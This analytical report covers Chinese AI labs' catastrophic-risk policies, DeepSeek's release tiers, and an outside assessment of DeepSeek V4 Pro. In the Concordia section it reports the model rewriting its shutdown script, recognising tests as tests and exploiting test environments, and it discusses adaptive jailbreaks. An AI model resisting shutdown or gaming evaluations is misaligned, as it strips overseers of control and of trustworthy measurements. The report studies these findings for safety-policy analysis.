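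Anthropic wrote that it "chose" to limit Mythos Preview, and California's disclosure law did not require it to withhold the model. By August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models, but those would not have applied to Mythos Preview because Anthropic had never planned to release its weights.

GLM-5.4 will be a better test of Zhipu's intentions than GLM-5.3 was, because the company has now had time to study the criticism. If outside testers find that the published weights are much worse at writing exploits than the hosted model, the "hardening" will have made a change that users can't avoid just by running the model themselves. If the two perform equally well, the delay will again have protected people mainly while it lasted.

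## DeepSeek's risk policy and the outside tests of its models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. This was the company's first written statement of when it would refuse to publish a model's weights. In July it had been one of three companies to fail the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A week before the summary appeared, Concordia AI published an assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned, which makes it possible to check the new rules against a real model's behaviour.

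DeepSeek soon removed the policy from the transparency page of its website. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the removal on 4 December, without giving a reason, and described the policy from copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, or it may not have expected so many developers to take it as a sign that open weights were ending. Until the company restores or replaces the document, outsiders can't be sure that the policy is in force.

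### How DeepSeek decides what to release

The policy requires separate approvals for a hosted service and an open-weight release. In each of the four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release would make the risk acceptable.

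Liu drew from the policy a distinction between a model's ability to deceive people and its inclination to do so. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries is less dangerous than one that often tries. How well safeguards work can depend on how the model is released, so before an open release evaluators turn off the service's filters and test the model again.

They also compare the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, and use the results to place it in one of three tiers for each risk area.

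| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the model against red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
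| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Also show, in an internal record, a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A red line is a level of risk that its drafters consider intolerable. A model's overall ability does not affect the tier, since a mediocre model can be dangerous in one area. DeepSeek's August model came close to being an example. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) called the model's general benchmark results weak but its ability to find security flaws impressive.

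Evaluators estimate how likely and how severe each danger they identify is, and how uncertain they are. According to 智东西, they also record how much risk the model adds to what already exists and how much such additions add up to. If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can pause, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek says it will evaluate models during training, before launch and after major updates. Most updates apparently reach the Chinese public without a new filing, so the company's own review may be the only one they get. Each model card, the document that accompanies a release, should summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why DeepSeek decided to publish the model.

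### An imagined release

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called V5, and its evaluators score the model's dangerous ability in each area from 0 to 100. The scores are invented, and the policy has no such scale.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight rival | Leading closed rival | V5 | V5's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 72 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 70 | 80 | 64 | L1 |
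| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 57 | L3 |

With its filters on, V5 passes the review for the hosted service and goes online. The evaluators then test it without filters. They find nothing that requires a further review for weapons or manipulation, but they must do a red-line analysis in the other two areas.

The policy's red lines depend on where people use a model, who might cause harm with it, and what it enables them to do. For cyberattacks, the evaluators might ask whether a small criminal gang running V5 on rented machines could use it to shut down a hospital's network. If the gang would still need a skilled hacker at several steps, the evaluators might decide that V5 had not crossed the line. If it had, DeepSeek would have to reduce the risk, preferably with a measure that still works after people download the model, such as retraining it.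 DeepSeek might also give security companies the weights a few weeks before release.

Loss of control is a harder case. For example, V5 might be able to copy itself to another machine in a laboratory but unable to pay for computing power or hide from people looking for it. The ethics committee would have to decide whether that leaves a sufficient margin of safety. If it does, DeepSeek would write down the reasons and publish the weights. Otherwise, V5 would stay on the company's servers, where DeepSeek could still earn money from it.

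One L3 rating is therefore enough to block release of the weights, even though V5 is ordinary in two of the four areas. Liang Wenfeng promised investors in May that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model, and this rule is the first written exception to that promise.

### Where the text came from

DeepSeek's definitions of the four risks closely follow the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Following the code can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is not conclusive proof. The code names the same four kinds of risk, but unlike DeepSeek's definitions, it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

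Some of the similarities are too specific to be a coincidence. The code lists six stages of a weapon's life, from design to use, at which a model might help, and DeepSeek lists the same six in the same order. The code's entry on loss of control includes the odd term "self-reasoning", followed by self-replication and self-improvement. DeepSeek's definition, as 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) gives it, also starts with these three, then follows the code's order from deception and resistance to changed goals through to building new AI systems. DeepSeek's drafters almost certainly worked from the code or from a text based on it, such as a sample framework from METR (2025), which uses the same four categories.

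European law plausibly influenced DeepSeek's decision to borrow the code's definitions, but this is not established. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to foreign companies that offer sufficiently capable models in the EU, including open-weight models, and European regulators gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The code also provides for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks, and DeepSeek called its document a summary. But borrowing definitions is also an easy way to write a policy that foreign customers will recognise, and DeepSeek left out parts of the code that would restrict it more.

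DeepSeek's ethics committee follows a model in Chinese law. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial rules on ethics reviews in science and technology, which require a committee to have at least seven members, including a chair and vice chairs. DeepSeek's committee meets this requirement and has two vice chairs, according to Yicai Global. DeepSeek probably needed a committee under these rules and the March 2026 measure on AI ethics, whether or not it wrote a policy on catastrophic risk.

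Chinese regulation may have led DeepSeek to create the committee, but the company itself then chose to give it a veto over the release of weights in the top two tiers, a power the 2023 rules don't require.

The 2023 rules call for a committee that includes experts in ethics and law as well as the relevant science, and some members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek draws its committee's members from management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. Those experts might have no vote. If the committee has no permanent outside members, it seems to fall short of the rules, though the full policy may provide for some.

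DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its red lines. The framework has five red lines in the four areas, probably because it treats chemical and biological weapons separately, as Concordia does in its tests. An earlier version also had yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The laboratory applied that version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found no model that had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

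In the earlier version, crossing a red line could be a reason to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. DeepSeek promises to evaluate models during training, but its commitment to stop applies only to their release. A model too dangerous to release could therefore still help DeepSeek's engineers build its successor. This omission is significant because the policy counts self-improvement as a form of loss of control.

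### Tiers that move with the competition

A rival's release could quickly loosen DeepSeek's review of a new model. In early August 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, which was more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored. If DeepSeek had used only this test, a new DeepSeek model scoring 45% would have been rated L2. Later that month, Zhipu ended its two-week delay and published GLM-5.3, which had scored 54.4%. The DeepSeek model would then have dropped to L1 and no longer needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

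A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who can already download GLM-5.3 gains little from a weaker DeepSeek model, so withholding that model would deprive honest users of it for almost no benefit. The argument weakens if DeepSeek's model is much cheaper to run than GLM-5.3, because more attackers can then afford to use it, or if it refuses fewer requests.

The argument doesn't work well for loss of control. If a business lets an AI agent run its computers and the agent disables its own shutdown script, the business is no safer because another company has published a model that is better at escaping. Much of the danger comes from how each copy behaves wherever someone uses it, so the number of copies matters even when none of them is the most capable.

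Relative tiers also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. If one lab publishes a dangerous model with little testing, every lab with a policy like DeepSeek's can publish a slightly weaker one after only a standard assessment. The EU code also lets companies do less work on a model that resembles an earlier one, but unlike DeepSeek's policy, it requires them to have good grounds to consider the earlier model safe.

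Rivals can slow this process by making their own open models less dangerous. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of releasing weights. But GLM-5.3's weights are still available, so these measures can't reduce the capabilities people can already get from it.

DeepSeek's estimate of accumulated risk could help here. If evaluators found that five small increases in ability had together made attacks much easier, they could object to the sixth even if the model was only L1. But the policy doesn't specify how much accumulated risk would require stopping a release.

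The choice of tests also affects the result. According to NIST, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 did worse on some benchmarks missing from the company's own report, including one on hacking. DeepSeek has an interest in tests that make its models look capable in marketing but less capable in a risk review, where a low score means less scrutiny. Testers can also get a low score by accident, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did when it first tested GLM-5.3.

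### Judgement, secrecy and enforcement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to decide whether a model is too close to a red line. By contrast, the EU code calls for companies to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how they chose them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Under METR's sample framework, the company also estimates when its models might reach higher tiers. DeepSeek's evaluators could reach L3 without first agreeing on how large a safety margin they wanted.

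Relying on judgement has advantages. A fixed score can become meaningless once most models achieve it, and an experienced tester can notice a danger that benchmarks miss. Western frameworks also leave a lot to judgement. But a vague limit is easier to stretch when a release is late and a competitor has just launched a better model.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this happens. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally and does not promise to publish it, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* points out. The model card should give the main findings and the reasons for release, which is more than DeepSeek has usually published. But a reader could learn from the card that the committee considered the margin sufficient without learning how large the margin was or whether any member disagreed.

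DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to rewrite an inconvenient result. But product and operations staff sit on the committee, and Liang controls the company. The EU code similarly asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk and to base release decisions on whether the risk is acceptable, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A regulator can ask a company covered by the AI Act for evidence, but no outside body is responsible for enforcing DeepSeek's policy, and the filing rules do not cover open weights.

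Some of the safeguards for open releases are also weak. DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use will cover the four kinds of harm, but it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people do with them. To do so, the company would have to add separate terms or change the licence, and neither would deter someone planning an attack. It also promises to monitor reports of problems after release, but once the weights are public, it can use those reports only to improve later models.

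Despite these gaps, the policy gives critics something specific to check. If DeepSeek publishes a model that outside testers rank above the best open-weight rival at hacking, its model card should show that the company evaluated the cyber risk and explain why it released the model. Critics could tell within hours if that explanation were missing or empty.

### Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro

DeepSeek has already paid for one outside evaluation of the kind that its model cards are meant to summarise. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek launched on 13 August. Concordia published it on 26 November, 15 weeks after the launch, so its findings came too late to influence the release. But the assessment was made public, unlike the 2025 evaluation that Chang and Hsiao described.

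Under the agreement, Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results. These are good terms for a commissioned study, but they don't remove every conflict of interest, because Concordia may want more work from DeepSeek and also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses. Concordia did, however, publish several results that were unfavorable to DeepSeek.

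Concordia compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor, two open-weight rivals (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It combined standard benchmarks with deliberate attacks, tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, and checked whether the model might have seen the questions during training. It also searched the logs for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, refused a task meant to measure its ability, or cheated.

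In all five areas that Concordia tested, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models:

- **Cyberattacks:** It could help a user find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** It beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and could help with problems in laboratory work and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences.
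- **Chemistry:** It knew a great deal, but other models were better at advanced reasoning and knew more about hazardous compounds.
- **Manipulation:** Its covert attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided harmful persuasion more often than before, but still less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control:** It had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act secretly over long periods.

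V4 Pro's safeguards were a bigger concern. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Concordia tested the model through an API, so it measured what a determined user can achieve with prompts and did not test the effects of retraining the weights.

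In the same evaluation, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Neither figure reliably estimates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Concordia found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests. This might have led it to behave better than usual, in which case the true rate would be higher. It might also have treated the test as a puzzle and disabled the script as the apparent solution, in which case the true rate would be lower.

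The difference between 40% and 12% is more informative, though it too could partly reflect how the model responded to being tested. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines should assume that the model may interfere with a shutdown script it can edit. The company can guard against this by keeping the shutdown controls where the model has no permission to change them. The behaviour is less dangerous for now because V4 Pro has limited ability to copy itself or act secretly, but a more capable successor that behaved the same way would be harder to stop.

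Concordia also saw V4 Pro look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems as intended. Concordia found few cases in which the model had taken an exact shortcut, so cheating probably doesn't explain most of the scores. But an agent that looks for ways around the rules of a test may also do so when given real work.

Reuters reports that Fangcun AI, which also tests models, ran the October test in which a DeepSeek model could still disable its shutdown software. Because two testers found the same problem, it is less likely to be a quirk of one test. But both used artificial situations, which V4 Pro is evidently good at recognising.

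If DeepSeek's evaluators agreed with Concordia's comparison, V4 Pro would now be L1 in every risk area. DeepSeek could then publish it after a standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or the ethics committee's approval, even though the model often rewrites its shutdown script and its safeguards become much less effective under attack. The evaluators could still object, because they are supposed to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. But the tiers, which determine how closely DeepSeek reviews a model, depend mainly on whether a rival's model is more capable.

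## Does regulation do the work of leaders' beliefs?

Chinese rules make every lab control political content, whatever its leader believes. They explain much less of what the labs have done about catastrophic risk. Between August and December 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek each took different precautions, none of them required by any published rule. These steps followed a sharp rise in models' hacking ability, which is probably the main reason for them. Official pressure may have contributed, but outsiders can see little of it.

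### What each explanation predicts

Regulation, leaders' beliefs, and ability combined with competition should each leave a different pattern in what labs do.

| Comparison | If regulation substitutes for belief | If leaders' beliefs drive conduct | If ability and competition drive conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between risks | Labs take care over the risks in the rules and neglect others | Labs with worried leaders work on catastrophic risks unasked | Labs act on whichever dangerous skill their models have gained |
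| Between Chinese labs | Labs act alike | Conduct varies with the leader | Labs with the most dangerous models, or the most to lose, act first |
| Across countries | Binding rules make a lab careful even if its leader is not worried | Worried leaders run careful labs anywhere | Labs take similar precautions at similar levels of ability |
| Over time | Precautions follow new rules | Precautions follow a change of mind or of leader | Precautions follow jumps in ability |

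Some of these predictions overlap. Two labs with equally dangerous models and the same regulator would act alike whether regulation or ability was responsible, so differences between labs are more informative than similarities. The causes can also work together, since neither a rule against releasing dangerous models nor a leader's fear of them has any effect until a lab has such a model.

### Censorship, hacking and loss of control

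The labs' safety precautions largely match what the rules require. They test their models' answers to political questions, as the filing procedure requires. The procedure does not cover biological weapons, and by mid-2026 DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had published no assessment of that risk for their flagship models. DeepSeek did not publish a policy of testing for it before releasing weights until December.

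Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for the Asia Society, heard a similar account. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control was almost absent from the labs' priorities. Developers followed the government's rules and already considered them burdensome. A lab with this attitude has little reason to test for a catastrophic risk until an official asks it to.

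Paul Triolo, who attended for the same organisation, was more optimistic. He thought Chinese ideas about safety had changed a great deal in a year and were starting to include loss of control and weapons. But his main examples were research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and he saw little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release. Both men may be right if researchers close to the state take catastrophic risk seriously while companies wait for instructions.

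Several people told Graylin that American chip controls made safety worse because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. They said Washington would therefore allow more chips into China if it really cared about safety. Chinese labs want the chips anyway, so they have a reason to say this. The argument is still plausible, since a lab with too few chips will probably put training before testing. But a lab that treats safety as a legal duty could use any extra chips to build a better model.

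Technicians at Moonshot drew a different conclusion from the same shortage of computing power. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of visits in spring 2026, reports that they called safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little compute. If they meant their models were too weak to be dangerous, they should become more cautious as the models improve, which is what the ability explanation predicts.

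The labs' precautions against hacking don't fit the idea that regulation determines where labs take care. Zhipu delayed a release and Moonshot weakened a model because of hacking ability, even though the chatbot standard has no questions about malware. Hacking has also improved most visibly of the dangerous skills that outsiders have measured in Chinese models.

Some safety work on AI agents also came before the rules. Technicians told Lingua Sinica they had been trying for months to make agents safe, and the CAC published its guidelines on agents only after the visit. One developer's main difficulty was stopping an agent from hacking into websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and borrowed ideas from METR, the American evaluation organisation.

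An agent that attacks websites is also a bad product, so the team had a commercial reason to fix the behavior. Customers are less likely to discover that an agent would disable its shutdown script, because few will test for it. This may be one reason Chinese models have improved more at refusing misuse than at accepting shutdown.

### Chinese labs under the same rules

The labs differ even in how they handle politics, where the rules are strictest, so the pass mark evidently leaves them some freedom in how they meet it. When a Lingua Sinica writer tested their models, those from Zhipu and Moonshot discussed China's human rights record more readily, while those from Alibaba and DeepSeek kept closer to the Party's position. The writer suspected that company culture and target markets mattered more than the regulator, and had heard in one conversation that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off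 approach. In Alex Colville's 2025 test, however, Zhipu's model gave answers as guarded as DeepSeek's on Uyghur culture, so the differences may depend on the question or the model version.

The labs differ more on catastrophic risk. Zhipu held back weights for two weeks, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data. DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights without publishing a cyber assessment and wrote a detailed release policy months later. Shared rules alone can't explain these differences.

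Leaders' beliefs explain some of the labs' safety conduct. Zhipu's leaders have shown the most concern about loss of control, and Zhipu was the first Chinese lab known to delay releasing model weights on safety grounds. But Moonshot changed its training data within about six months of its technicians calling safety research overrated. The technicians were talking mainly about superintelligence, so they could have dismissed that danger and still worried about hackers. DeepSeek's conduct is harder to explain by belief, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed no fear of AI in nearly four hours with investors.

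Company size may matter too. Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described his conversations there, without naming anyone, in *Nathan Goes to China*, an Anthropic-sponsored episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He had the impression that large technology companies did more safety work than start-ups, perhaps because they had more to lose. Senior staff at one large company, including its general counsel and its head of AI security, insisted that they cared about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They also received a daily report on the American safety debate from an AI agent.

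Labenz also cited a Concordia AI review in which five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding that only 3.6% of releases had a published result, because Concordia counted companies, and a company could qualify with a single evaluation.

ByteDance's example supports the idea that size matters. The company has reportedly formed an AI data and safety department at the same level as Seed, its AI research unit, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed created its own alignment and preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026)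 described the team as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab.

Yet the best-documented changes to the models themselves came from Zhipu and Moonshot, which are much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba. Release strategy probably explains this. Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of their strongest models, so they have to decide what to do about a dangerous skill before release, while they still control the weights. ByteDance and Alibaba keep their strongest models on their own servers and can add or change filters later, largely out of public view.

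Chinese start-ups also have an argument for doing less on safety. Labenz compared their attitude to Meta's when it released the Llama models, which was that American labs had already offered similar abilities for about a year and nothing terrible had happened. This argument gets weaker as a lab catches up. DeepSeek's policy applies a version of it by requiring only a standard assessment for a model weaker than the best open-weight rival.

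The rules have not led many Chinese companies to publish safety frameworks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found safety frameworks for only one of five agents from Chinese-incorporated companies, compared with 15 of all 30 agents in the index. The index notes that the Chinese companies might comply with the rules but not document it publicly.

### Anthropic, xAI and Mistral

Anthropic fits the belief explanation well. Dario Amodei has warned of catastrophe, and his company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 although no law required it to.

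But Elon Musk has also warned of the dangers. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training and supported Amodei's slowdown in 2026, yet xAI failed the July AI Safety Index. California's disclosure law covers both companies, so neither that law nor their leaders' public warnings can explain the difference. Musk may be less worried than he sounds, or he may think the safest outcome is for his own company to win. But if we infer his beliefs from xAI's conduct, we can't then use them to explain that conduct.

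Mistral's chief executive has mocked talk of AGI, and his company also failed the index, as we would expect if leaders' beliefs shape safety conduct. Mistral is based in the EU, but its failure is only weak evidence against the effect of regulation, because the index appeared a month before European regulators gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Mistral's conduct in 2027 will be a fairer test of the Act.

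The prospect of enforcement did seem to affect American companies. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law probably helped lead xAI to publish a fuller framework, and to that modest extent regulation substituted for leaders' beliefs. But some of the companies' frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions, and a framework with those gaps may still leave a company free to release what it likes.

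Labenz argued that most of the difference between American and Chinese safeguards would disappear if one left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaders of both companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both companies have some of the world's strongest models, so their example doesn't show whether safeguards depend on leaders' beliefs or on how capable the models are. Google fits neither explanation well, because Demis Hassabis also signed the statement and Google's models are among the strongest, but Labenz considered its safeguards weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

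Comparing labs when their models have similar abilities is more useful than comparing them on the same date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute placed V4 Pro's performance on narrow hacking tasks between that of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in August and November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety assessments with those models, but DeepSeek published nothing comparable when it launched V4 Pro. Being some months behind therefore doesn't explain the difference.

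A model's ability better explains when a lab holds it back. In Anthropic's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was almost as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. So both companies delayed or limited a release at a similar level of ability. But Anthropic kept its model's weights private, while Zhipu published its weights after two weeks. A model's ability may determine when a lab becomes cautious, while the leader's beliefs and the lab's business model may determine how cautious it becomes.

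### August to December 2026

Chinese companies took most of their known precautions within four months, during which officials at home and labs abroad were also active.

| 2026 | Company steps | Official and foreign measures |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | | Chinese officials discuss limits on advanced models with companies |
| August | ByteDance forms a safety department; Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights | EU regulators gain enforcement powers |
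| September | | The CAC warns about loss of control; Amodei calls for a slowdown; TC260 issues version 3.0 of its framework |
| October | ByteDance's Seed forms an alignment team; Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro | Two Chinese ministries propose export controls |
| November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights | China's planning agency promises faster legislation; Qiushi warns about loss of control; OpenAI announces a training pause |
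| December | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy | |

No published rule required the companies to take any of these steps. ByteDance and Zhipu acted before TC260 updated its framework and before Concordia AI reported, on 10 September, that the CAC had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology.

But the companies acted after the private talks. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report of 7 July, described discussions of licences for the strongest models and restrictions on funding for AI start-ups. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their models' weights. All three later took a step that looked cautious, which would make sense if they expected a rule. Moonshot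 and DeepSeek also took such steps, though the report did not list them among the companies consulted.

Official activity is so frequent that the order of events is weak evidence that a lab was responding to the state. From 14 September to 3 December, every day except 15 October fell within 30 days after TC260's new framework, the export-control proposal or the planning agency's announcement. A lab that acted on a random day in that period would therefore almost certainly have seemed to be responding to one of them.

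Lead times are more informative. They rule out the export proposal as the cause of Moonshot's change to K3.1 Pro, but they are less useful for DeepSeek's policy because the company has not disclosed when it began drafting.

The changes in ability came at about the right time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Concordia AI reported on 12 August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 two days later. Models improve so often that a lab can nearly always point to a recent advance, but such a large rise in the risk indices was unusual.

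The companies cited their models' growing abilities as the reason. Zhipu said GLM-5.3's hacking skill had developed faster than expected, and ByteDance referred to its increasingly capable models. DeepSeek wrote that models' abilities had risen sharply and that a growing body of research showed they might cause systemic harm. A company might say the same if officials had pressured it, since this explanation also advertises its products. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke also linked the industry's growing attention to safety to the accelerating technology race.

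Leaders' beliefs explain conduct least well between May and December, because an unchanged belief can't explain a change in conduct. In May, Liang promised to release the weights of even his strongest model. By December, his company had a policy that could stop it from doing so. He may have changed his mind in between, but he has not said so publicly.

### Enforcing a minimum and prompting extra precautions

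Regulation can substitute for belief by enforcing a minimum, so that a lab has to take a precaution even if its leader sees no danger. Chinese rules clearly do this for political content, labelling and the filtering of training data. They also require companies to set up an ethics committee to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. As of early December 2026, no published Chinese rule enforces a minimum level of testing for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks.

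Regulation can also lead labs to take precautions that are not yet required. A lab may act early because it expects a rule, wants to prevent a stricter one or has learned from officials what worries them. Chinese companies are well placed to learn what officials are planning or worried about. Labenz heard that they were in contact with the CAC every week and sometimes every day, and that they expected safety standards to rise. DeepSeek's ethics committee may reflect both legal requirements and voluntary precaution, since the law required a committee but did not require it to have a veto over releasing weights.

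Zhipu's delay is the most plausible case of official pressure prompting an extra precaution, partly because officials could easily see it. But the model's test results alone could explain the delay.

Expecting rules can also make labs less careful. According to Lingua Sinica, the industry seemed to assume that each company should do as much as possible before officials gave it "a tap on the shoulder". A lab that expects a ban on publishing strong models has a reason to publish quickly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministries were still accepting comments on their export controls, though it may have planned that date long before.

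The state's leading role might also discourage companies from setting their own standards. Labenz guessed that Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published the frameworks they had promised partly because they saw setting standards as the government's job and might have thought it disrespectful to publish their own. No company told him this. DeepSeek did publish a policy, which counts against his guess, but it took the document down within about a day and hasn't explained why.

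If Labenz is right, strict rules on one risk could lead a lab to do less about others. A founder who might have worried about engineered viruses could assume that the government would ask about them if they mattered. But according to the law professor Zhang Linghan, the government relies partly on researchers to report such problems, so each side could be waiting for the other to raise them.

### Are rules sturdier than a founder's convictions?

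The best argument for rules is that they don't depend on one person. Hassabis left Google in August 2026, and his successors may not share his fears. Competition can also override founders' convictions while they are still in charge. Labenz pointed out that Anthropic had dropped many of the firm commitments in its safety policy to apply certain safeguards if tests gave certain results. He thought it had done so partly to avoid falling behind less careful rivals.

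A rule that covers every domestic lab reduces that pressure, because obeying it doesn't put one lab at a disadvantage to the others. It also applies to the least careful lab, which is especially important for open weights, since an attacker needs only one dangerous model and will choose the one with the fewest restrictions. Amodei's beliefs can keep Anthropic's weights private, but they don't affect what Zhipu publishes.

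China has shown it can enforce such rules even when this hurts its own industry. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies with models comparable to ChatGPT could not open them to the public for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Zhipu, before its stock-market listing, warned investors about the heavy burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute concluded that, on some of its indicators, Chinese law gave companies there stronger basic accountability than Western companies had.

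The main reply is that the rules last only as long as the state's priorities do. The Carnegie Endowment has described how Beijing alternates between control and growth. Attention to catastrophic risk can also fade while regulation continues, as when TC260's warnings about deceptive AI and weapons disappeared from the 2025 chatbot test. Geopolitechs observed in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC had not hurried to issue further binding rules after those on generative AI, and had worked through TC260's guidance instead. Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that frontier safety ranked below AI development and economic growth in Chinese policy.

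Government priorities also change outside China. On 12 June 2026, according to RANE, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5. For years before that, the US government had mostly left such decisions to the labs.

A government can relax a rule for every lab under its authority at once, whereas five founders with different convictions are unlikely to all lose them at the same time. Varied convictions therefore protect better than rules against a careless government, though rules are the better protection when a single lab is careless.

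Officials also need the skill to enforce a rule about dangerous abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that regulators with the relevant authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that China and the United States both have a version of this problem. A regulator can check a chatbot's answers about history with a list of questions, but testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes secure laboratories, as well as biologists and expert testers, most of whom work outside the regulator.

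Another weakness is that a national rule mainly protects the nation that makes it. Labenz thought officials were comfortable with open weights partly because they believed they could shut down a dangerous model inside China. They could order cloud companies to stop running it and perhaps find secret operators by their electricity use. Almost no other government could do this, so a release that China could partly reverse at home would be permanent in Brazil or Kenya. A regulator in Beijing has less reason to think about those countries than a founder who fears for humanity as a whole, unless the harm could spread back to China, as an engineered virus might.

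### What weakens the inference

There are too few labs to establish a reliable pattern between leaders' beliefs and their labs' precautions. Suppose that two of the four main leaders were secretly worried about catastrophe, and that exactly two of the four labs took strong precautions. Even if the precautions had nothing to do with the leaders' beliefs, the two worried leaders would run the two careful labs one time in six. The real cases are less clear-cut, and each lab has faced a serious decision in only a few releases.

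Most Chinese models have also been some months behind the best American ones, and Clark noted that the gap in hacking ability was somewhat larger on long tasks. A lab that has never trained a model like Mythos hasn't had to decide whether to keep it from general release, so the lack of such a precaution is weak evidence about what the lab would do with one.

Open-weight release makes the comparison harder because it may result from a leader's beliefs and also shapes the lab's conduct. Liang may favour publishing because he sees little danger. Once he has built a company around open weights, he also has commercial reasons to play the danger down. Graylin's contacts said that business explained openness better than politics did, and that Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed was also commercial.

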